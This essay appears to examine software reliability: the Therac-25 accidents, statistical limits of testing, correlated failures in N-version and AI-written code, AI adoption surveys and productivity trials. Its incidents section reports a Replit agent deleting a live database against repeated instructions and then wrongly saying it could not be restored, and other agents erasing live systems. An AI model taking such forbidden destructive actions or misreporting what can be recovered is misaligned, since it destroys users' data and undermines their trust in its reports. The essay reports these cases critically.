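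The software ran several tasks in turn that passed information through shared variables. This allowed a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which task reaches a shared value first. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back up the screen, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom within a few seconds. But the program had treated her entries as complete when the cursor first reached the bottom, and it had begun to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for changes throughout that time, but a coding mistake made it check only while setting the first magnet, so it missed her correction. The task that moved the turntable did pick up the correction, so the turntable went to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray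 strength.

The patient died of his injuries, and so did a second man who received an overdose at the same clinic three weeks later. The clinic's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault. It appeared only when someone edited the screen quickly, as operators learned to do with practice, so a slower tester could easily have missed it.

A different fault caused the last accident, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was preparing for a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a setup test. On each pass, it checked the turntable only if a variable called Class3 was not zero. The programmer had tried to keep Class3 above zero by adding one each time, but the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255. On every 256th pass it went back to zero, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that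 moment, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. AECL corrected the fault by storing a fixed number in Class3.

After the accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Those faults had injured nobody because the interlocks had stopped the beam. The Therac-20's good record depended on both the software and the interlocks, but AECL kept the software and removed the interlocks in the Therac-25. Designers of suspension bridges made a similar mistake when they copied Roebling's bridges but left out his stays and trusses.

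AECL had received warnings about its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped and its display showed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed each time this happened. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. Operators were used to such interruptions, and one clinic had about forty on some days.

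AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not make the switch fail. It changed the design so that the computer could still detect the turntable's position if one switch broke, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device independent of the computer to verify the position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it. In February 1986, after the clinic at Yakima reported its first suspected overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. As at Quebec, people died for lack of an independent check that someone had requested well beforehand.

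The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986. After the second Yakima accident it asked AECL to tell customers not to use the machine for routine treatment, and AECL eventually added hardware safeguards. The accidents also exposed a gap in the reporting rules, which required manufacturers but not hospitals to report serious injuries. A congressional study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. US law has required hospitals to report such incidents since 1990. Engineers' habits have changed less, according to Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents. She finds that many engineers still have too much confidence in software, and that where machines have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

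### Hoare's answer

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who had helped invent the methods for proving programs correct, published *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* in 1996. Researchers had once expected errors to prevent programs from growing very large. By rough estimates, programs still reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, or 10,000 to 100,000 in a program of ten million lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on programs of that size, and Hoare cited research in which MacKenzie attributed only ten or so deaths, most of them from radiotherapy, to software errors.

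Hoare argued that programmers had adopted the ordinary habits of engineers. They reviewed designs before building them, aimed tests at the likeliest faults, and kept correcting products that were already in wide use. They also over-engineered. As computers became cheaper, programmers could use simple, wasteful methods in place of clever ones and add code that checked for trouble while the program ran. Proof had helped mostly indirectly, by giving programmers better languages and clearer ways of thinking.

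This is a convincing account of telephone exchanges and popular operating systems, whose many users soon find the common faults. It is less reassuring for the first users of a new program, and about rare faults, which users hardly ever report and testers would need an enormous number of trials to find. The low number of deaths also depends partly on how one classifies accidents. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to misunderstood requirements and poor usability. The overflow at Yakima was plainly a bug, but it could harm a patient only because AECL had removed the interlocks.

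### Why programs have no spare strength

Hoare compared over-engineering in software to a bridge builder's factor of safety, but he admitted nobody could express it as a number. Programmers have no equivalent of thickening a boiler's plates, and a single wrong character can completely change what a program does.

In Fortran, for example, the line "DO 10 I = 1,10" tells the computer to repeat the following steps ten times. Backus's team had made the compiler ignore spaces, partly because the people who punched the cards often miscounted them. If a programmer types a full stop in place of the comma, the compiler therefore reads the line as an instruction to store the number 1.10 under the name "DO10I". This is valid Fortran, so no error message appears, and the steps run once instead of ten times.

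Adding more code would not make up for a wrong character the way thicker plate makes up for a weak rivet. The Therac-25 also supports Jackson's warning about relying on earlier successes. Its software checked the turntable correctly on 255 passes and skipped the check on the 256th.

Programmers can, however, limit how far a mistake spreads. Kang and Shaw point out that programmers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. An operating system gives each program its own area of memory, so one can crash without damaging the others. Memory-safe languages such as Java stop a program that tries to write outside the space set aside for its data, whereas a C program may carry on and corrupt unrelated data. Designers also use redundancy, such as a second computer that takes over when the first fails.

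These measures partly serve as a factor of safety, but each protects against particular kinds of failure. Redundancy works well against worn-out parts but badly against programming errors, since two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. AECL's new, redundant switch arrangement did nothing about the faults in the software. Isolation could stop a crash in a clinic's booking program from taking down the clinic's medical records, but the booking program could still give two patients the same appointment. For a machine that can kill, the best safety margin is probably a safeguard outside the program, like the Therac-20's interlocks, that prevents the worst outcome whatever the software does.

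### Is AI the next compiler?

Programmers used to distrust compilers and read their output, but hardly any do now. Many advocates of AI coding expect programmers to come to trust AI-written code too and stop reading it, but Trail of Bits rejected the comparison in December 2025.

The firm also objects that compilers are predictable. A language model given the same request twice will probably write two different programs, and it may behave differently again after an update. This matters less than it seems to, because a team can ask for a piece of code once, then save and test it, and the saved version won't change by itself. Human programmers wouldn't write the same program twice either. Kang and Shaw add that software engineers already deal with parts that change without notice, such as online services run by other companies.

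Trail of Bits argues more convincingly that even a perfectly predictable model would have to guess what people meant. A request to add error handling to a function might mean checking its inputs, returning an error code or keeping a log. Fortran came with a 51-page manual that defined what each statement meant. A customer could use it to show that the compiler had made a mistake, and IBM could then correct the mistake for everyone. But suppose a clinic wants a day's notice for cancellations, and an agent writes a program that lets patients cancel an hour beforehand. The clinic's one-line request wouldn't show that the agent was wrong, and correcting the program wouldn't prevent the same mistake at the next clinic.

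Trail of Bits acknowledges that compilers don't preserve everything a programmer cares about. Some encryption code must take the same time whatever data it handles, because an attacker could work out a password from differences in timing. Until recently, programmers had no good way to make a compiler keep the timing constant. But most languages never guaranteed timing, so a careful programmer could know it wasn't covered. An English request has no such boundary between what it specifies and what it leaves open.

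Kang and Shaw give the best defense of comparing AI to compilers. They expect AI to let programmers work at a higher level, as compilers did, and they argue that strict correctness was never the right standard for most software. Much of it has no complete specification, and people judge it by whether it does its job. By that standard, a request in English can produce a good program without having one exact meaning. Kang and Shaw would check a program more thoroughly when a failure would do more harm and when people supervise it less.

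That argument for using AI-written code is sound, but it treats the agent as a programmer rather than a compiler. Teams have always reviewed and tested what programmers write, so Trail of Bits recommends treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer seeing the program for the first time.

The comparison with compilers works better when someone has specified exactly what the program must do and can check the result against that specification. Trail of Bits wants tools that could prove a model's changes preserve a program's intended behaviour. Such tools would give AI-written code something like a compiler's guarantee, but only for the behaviour people had specified.

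## How much reliability tests and second checkers can show

Most teams cannot prove that a program does what they intended, so they test it and ask another person or program to check it. Both methods give useful evidence, and one can estimate how much.

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the occasions when people use it. A team tries it on n occasions drawn at random from real use, and it passes every time. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely, say less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

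(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the program's failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a clinic's booking program handled 1,000 realistic test cancellations without an error, the upper bound on its error rate, at 95% confidence, would be 3 in 1,000. A program with that error rate would pass the whole test about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to one in a million, the clinic would need three million trials without an error.

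The same calculation applies to hours of operation. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing, engineers would have to run the system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

### What the calculation assumes

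The tests have to resemble real use. Someone who typed slowly could have run the Therac-25 thousands of times without triggering the fault that killed two patients at Tyler. Fuzz testing is good at finding crashes, but its random inputs don't match the mix that users produce, so a million clean fuzz runs don't show that a program fails less than three times in a million uses. The tests also have to catch wrong outputs. An agent can write thousands of tests overnight, but they are no use for measuring reliability if their oracle, the standard used to judge outputs, contains the same mistake as the program.

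The program also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Strictly, then, each change sets n back to zero. That is too strict when the change only corrects a spelling mistake on a screen, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much of the evidence still applies after a larger change. A program that agents alter several times a day never builds up a long record in any one version.

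### Software that must almost never fail

Even if a critical system meets a requirement of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering one such failure in thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In 1993 two pairs of researchers each concluded that nobody could show that software was this reliable.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that if software just met this target, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure running one copy, or 114 years running 10,000 copies at once.

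They then considered a common shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as testers find and fix faults, then extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But rarer faults are harder to find, and finding the 23rd would take hundreds of thousands of years.

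Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military command system. They also cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester will almost certainly miss such a fault, but if 5,000 customers run the program continuously, one of them will encounter it in a typical year.

Their best-known result concerns a program that has never failed. Suppose it has run for t₀ hours, and the observer has no other evidence and begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

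t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, engineers can therefore claim only a 50% chance of another thousand without failure, and a 10% chance of another nine thousand.

Someone who has good reasons to expect a reliable program before testing it can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that for a thousand hours of testing without failure to give even odds of a million more, the observer must already almost believe the program will run that long. A good record with the same development method also gives limited assurance. If someone starts with no opinion of a method and it then succeeds on all of n projects, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). So even if the next release is like the last ten, a team whose last ten agent-built releases all worked should still allow one chance in twelve that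 the next will fail.

These limits are much less severe for modest requirements. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British guidelines for nuclear power, designers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 clean trials would support that figure, and the plant relies on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the reliability it needs. Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive inputs. If a system handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, they could reach even the aviation target in little more than a year. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one important kind of case, though not in every case. The owner of an online shop or a clinic's booking system can learn much of what he needs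 to know from a few thousand realistic trials.

### Adding a second checker

If testing alone can't show enough, a second check might help, though it helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and two reviewers each miss 10% of them. The first misses 100. If the second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's, the second catches 90 of those 100, and 10 faults, or 1%, get past both. But if the second misses half of those 100 because both reviewers find the same things difficult, 50 faults, or 5%, get past both.

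Each reviewer still misses 10% either way, so a manager who measured them separately would see no difference. Correlated failure is the tendency of two supposedly separate checkers to go wrong on the same cases, and the only way to measure it is to compare their mistakes case by case.

Engineers once hoped to avoid the problem by having several teams write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

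Butler and Finelli show how much the chance of versions failing together depends on whether they fail independently. When three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million if their failures are independent, but could be as high as one in 100 if they aren't.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

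John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. They published the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that examined points on a radar screen and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student, before it entered the experiment.

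Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated represented about twenty years of use, and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. That is consistent with the 3/n bound on the failure rate after 200 tests without a failure, which is 1.5%.

If the 27 programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

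Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. The shared faults involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

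Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and some of his former students attacked the experiment. They objected that the program was small, that the students who wrote it had followed no rigorous method, and that 200 tests were too few. They also said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence, and that where failure rates had been published, the UCLA programs had been much less reliable. UCLA's specifications had also prescribed so much of the design that the versions could hardly differ. The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA experiment in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Its 20 programs, from four universities, also did not fail independently.

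The critics were right that one small program can't settle the matter for all software, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. Their experiment refuted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, but it also showed that having several versions helps. A single student program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed on only about one.

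Programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. But on hard inputs, both fail one time in a hundred, so they fail together once in 10,000 inputs.

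When the versions are very reliable, a team also can't rely on testing to show whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as two independent versions would fail together, but the team could test for a century and probably never see it happen.

### Do coding agents fail on the same inputs?

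Coding agents can now write 27 versions of a program, so teams no longer have to pay 27 programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight combinations produced programs that passed 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

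| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', though Shape of Code cautions that the students probably made more mistakes than professionals would have. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of about seventeen, but the agents' by only a factor of three. Even the factor of three overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of the agents' failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for three programs voting.

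Most of the remaining failures came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. When two of the three voting programs shared it, they outvoted the correct one.

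Ron and colleagues still see their results as strong evidence for using several versions, since 68% of the three-program groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. That argument is fair if extra versions cost almost nothing. But it doesn't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates together, and the experiment covered only one specification.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers first discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. The remaining programs had an average reliability of 88% individually, and a majority vote of five had 91%. The vote achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently,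 but only 24% when all five came from one model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution hardly helped. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed.

The best pair of models did slightly worse than the better model in that pair did alone, so a team might do better to pay for the strongest model than to take a vote among several. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models available, partly because of cost. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether the remaining mistakes will overlap less. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. The first study counted failed tests of programs, while the second compared answers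 to questions.

Models also make the same mistakes as each other outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of fifteen models scored 84%, less than the best model's 91%, even though for 98% of the questions at least one of the fifteen chose the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

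### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

A model that checks its own code is likely to repeat more of its mistakes than any other model would. It also sees its earlier work, which can mislead it further. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the models to write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests the models wrote without first producing the code caught 25%. The faults were chosen because they were hard to detect, so both figures are probably lower than a team would see in ordinary work. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

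Writing the tests first is therefore an easy improvement, but the model may misread the request in the same way when it writes the tests and the code. Suppose a clinic asks for "a day's notice" and means 24 hours, but the model thinks any time the day before will do. The code will let a patient cancel a 9 a.m. appointment at 11 the night before. The tests will pass, and the same model may well approve both the code and the tests when it reviews them. If 3% of a model's faults come from misreadings like this, and it repeats the misreading at every stage, then at least 3% of its faults will remain however many more tests and reviews the team asks it for.

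Having a different model review the code may help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the model that wrote the code and one by another model together covered more than two reviews by the model that wrote it. Small, cheap models from elsewhere offered no advantage over the model that wrote the code. Starting a fresh conversation, so that the same model couldn't see how it had written the code, improved its score by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

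What an AI reviewer knows about the business may matter more than which company made the model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which Claude reviewed five short functions, each with one planted bug, and found every bug in every run. When finding a bug required unwritten knowledge of the business, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range. For the clinic's booking program, a receptionist could quickly supply that knowledge.

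A team could measure the overlap in what its own checkers miss by planting faults and counting those that none of them catch. The 3/n bound applies here too, so to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of faults escape both the tests and the review, the team would need to plant about 300 faults and find that the tests or the review caught every one. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, because a team that planted only ordinary coding slips would learn very little about how well its checkers catch misread requests.

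## How routine AI coding has become, and what has failed in use

A team that hasn't measured what its own checkers miss can still look at what happened when other people shipped AI-written code, though that record is short. In June 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, one of the early line-completion tools. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could describe a problem in a chat and paste the answer into their program. With both tools, a person had to accept the suggested code before it was used. Anthropic released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. An agent can run commands itself, so if it has the password to a live database, it can delete the data before anyone has read the command.

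Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers about AI tools every year since 2023. The share using them rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Use of agents grew faster, from 31% of respondents in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

More than 30,000 people took Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey, which came out in October. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day. They mostly use AI to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Most programmers therefore keep agents away from live systems, though the code agents write still ends up there.

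### Who answers, and what they trust AI with

The people in these surveys chose to take part, so they may not be typical of programmers worldwide. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow changed its question in 2025 from whether people used AI tools to how often, so the 79% includes people who use them once a month or less. In 2026, fewer than half of respondents answered the questions about their attitude to AI and trust in it.

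Other surveys give higher figures. Scientific American reports that Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team (DORA) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in 2025 and found that 90% used AI at work. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, puts monthly use of AI coding tools at 92.7% in its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026). The figure depends on who answers and what counts as use, but most programmers clearly now use AI.

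Some programmers have little choice about using AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that he expected them all to use it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes companies pushing engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight. When an employer requires a tool, programmers can't drop it if it fails, so its use shows only what the employer believes.

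AI companies also publish figures for how much of their own code AI writes. In April 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said AI had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in his company's projects. Anthropic told Nolan in March 2026 that its share was between 70% and 90%. Both companies sell coding tools, so they benefit from reporting high figures, though Anthropic's is plausible given how its engineers describe their work. The share is probably lower outside such companies. In February 2026, the research group METR estimated that Claude Code had written about 4% of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, but that counts only one tool.

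The share of a company's code that AI wrote is also a poor measure of how much the company relies on AI. Ten thousand lines of routine tests raise that share far more than the ten lines that control who can open a patient's record. The share doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the code or how much they changed it before release.

The 2026 survey asked more directly about trust. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 14,304 people:

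| How far respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow combines the four answers that include some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is unsound because the earlier survey offered different answers. It asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that only 33% trusted it, down from 43% in 2024. A programmer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed her mind.

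Nearly everyone in the survey uses AI, but the more informative figure is the 6.6% who trust it with important decisions. Most of the others trust it where they can check the result or where a mistake would do little harm, which is sensible if they are good at checking.

### Do programmers judge their own results well?

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the uncertainty was large, ranging from 2% to 39% longer. After finishing, the programmers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

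The trial was small and measured speed, not faults. Still, people ought to find it easier to judge how long a task took than how reliable the result is, because they experience the time directly but have no sign of a fault until it causes a failure.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The ten people who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers finished 4% faster. Both results are also consistent with AI having no effect on speed.

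METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, for $50 an hour instead of the $150 METR had paid before. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

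From the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had predicted would go much faster with AI. If these estimates are right, the programmers had some idea where AI would help.

Between February and April 2026, METR also asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast and that their work was worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gain in value is lower partly because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain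 in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI, though they were just as sure that it was helping. The respondents may still have been right, since they were different people and were asked about value rather than speed.

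The problem remains when an AI makes the estimate. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven METR employees working with Claude Code and guess how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These figures depend on the model's guesses and cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent.

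Experienced engineers may be better at noticing faults in AI-written code. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by Fastly, a company that delivers websites' content, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior engineers. Nolan attributes the difference to juniors not yet seeing the faults they are adding. Seniors may also get harder work, including repairing other people's AI-written code.

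By 2026 AI was probably making many programmers faster, though nobody has measured by how much. Programmers' confidence is weak evidence about their speed and weaker evidence about whether the software is reliable, so it makes sense to look at what has gone wrong in use.

### When agents could reach live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent said this was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and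 live databases.

Masad's remedy resembles the interlocks on the Therac-20. Lemkin's instruction worked only if the agent followed it, but an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, even if the agent misreads its instructions.

In March 2026, Nolan described a similar accident that the engineer Alexey Grigorev had with Claude Code. He was using the agent to update a new website from a new laptop. Because of a small mistake in the laptop's setup, the agent's tools could not distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to remove, and they erased the site's network, services and database, including years of course records. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the site, helped him recover the data. Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but Grigorev had let it handle the changes from start to finish. He wrote that he had relied on it too much.

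The causes of both accidents are fairly clear because the people who lost the data described publicly what happened. The agents did harm by running commands, rather than by writing faulty code, and their owners noticed at once. A fault in the code itself may stay hidden for months, and if a reviewer catches it, outsiders seldom hear of it. David Loker, a vice president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on a false assumption about the company's systems and would have brought down its database if released. Public accounts of AI failures therefore probably overrepresent deletions relative to ordinary bugs.

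### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages on its website and app. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly one and that only one of the incidents had involved AI. It said that an engineering team's mistake had caused that incident, and that Amazon's systems had allowed the mistake to spread too far.

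Amazon had given a similar explanation, "user error", for an AWS outage in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes.

Amazon's account and the press reports could both be true. If an engineer gives an agent more access than it needs and the agent then makes a destructive change, both have made mistakes, and neither mistake alone would have caused the outage. Amazon sells a coding agent, so it has an obvious reason to emphasise the engineer's mistake. Journalists know that a story about AI bringing down Amazon will attract more readers than one about badly set permissions. Nobody outside Amazon can test its explanation the way Simmons tested Stephenson's after the Dee Bridge fell, by running trains over the part that still stood.

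Press reports in March also described a new rule at Amazon that would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule makes a specific person accountable for each change, but it will catch faults only if that person has time to study the code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing.

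### Have four in five organisations had an outage because of AI?

In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that write critical, complicated software. The technology site LeadDev reported in October that 81% of them said their organisation had suffered at least one outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

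That claim is weaker than the headline. A production incident is any fault that affects a live system, and it may be much smaller than an outage. "Linked to" also does not mean "caused by". The respondents were managers giving their impressions, and they all worked for large companies with difficult software, so they don't represent organisations in general.

Even if the 81% figure were accurate, we could learn little from it about how reliable AI-written code is, because large companies have many incidents. Suppose a company had sixteen in six months, and each had a one-in-ten chance of involving AI. The chance that at least one involved AI would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If AI wrote half of that company's code, its share of the incidents would be far smaller than its share of the code. Undo would also have needed to ask how many organisations had suffered an incident linked to code that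 people wrote, and presumably nearly all of them had.

Other surveys produced similar numbers. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, found that 82% of the technology leaders it surveyed had seen at least one production failure tied to AI-written code in six months. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, surveyed 500 American engineers and managers for *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026). One in four reported a complete system outage directly caused by AI-written code, which would be serious if they identified the cause correctly. But all three companies sell a remedy for the problem they measured, and all three asked whether something had happened at least once, so their similar results don't independently confirm each other.

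The surveys do support the more modest conclusion that AI-written code regularly causes trouble in large companies after release. In New Relic's survey, 94% of leaders rated AI-written code above human code when they reviewed it, yet 78% reported more incidents after it went live. In Undo's survey, leaders estimated that 35% of AI-written code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. Code that reads well but contains hidden faults would explain both findings.

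Releasing more changes would also increase the number of failures. If a team used to release 500 changes a month and 1% of them failed, it had five failures a month. If it now uses AI to release 1,000 a month and 1% still fail, its customers see ten failures, even though the code is as reliable as before.

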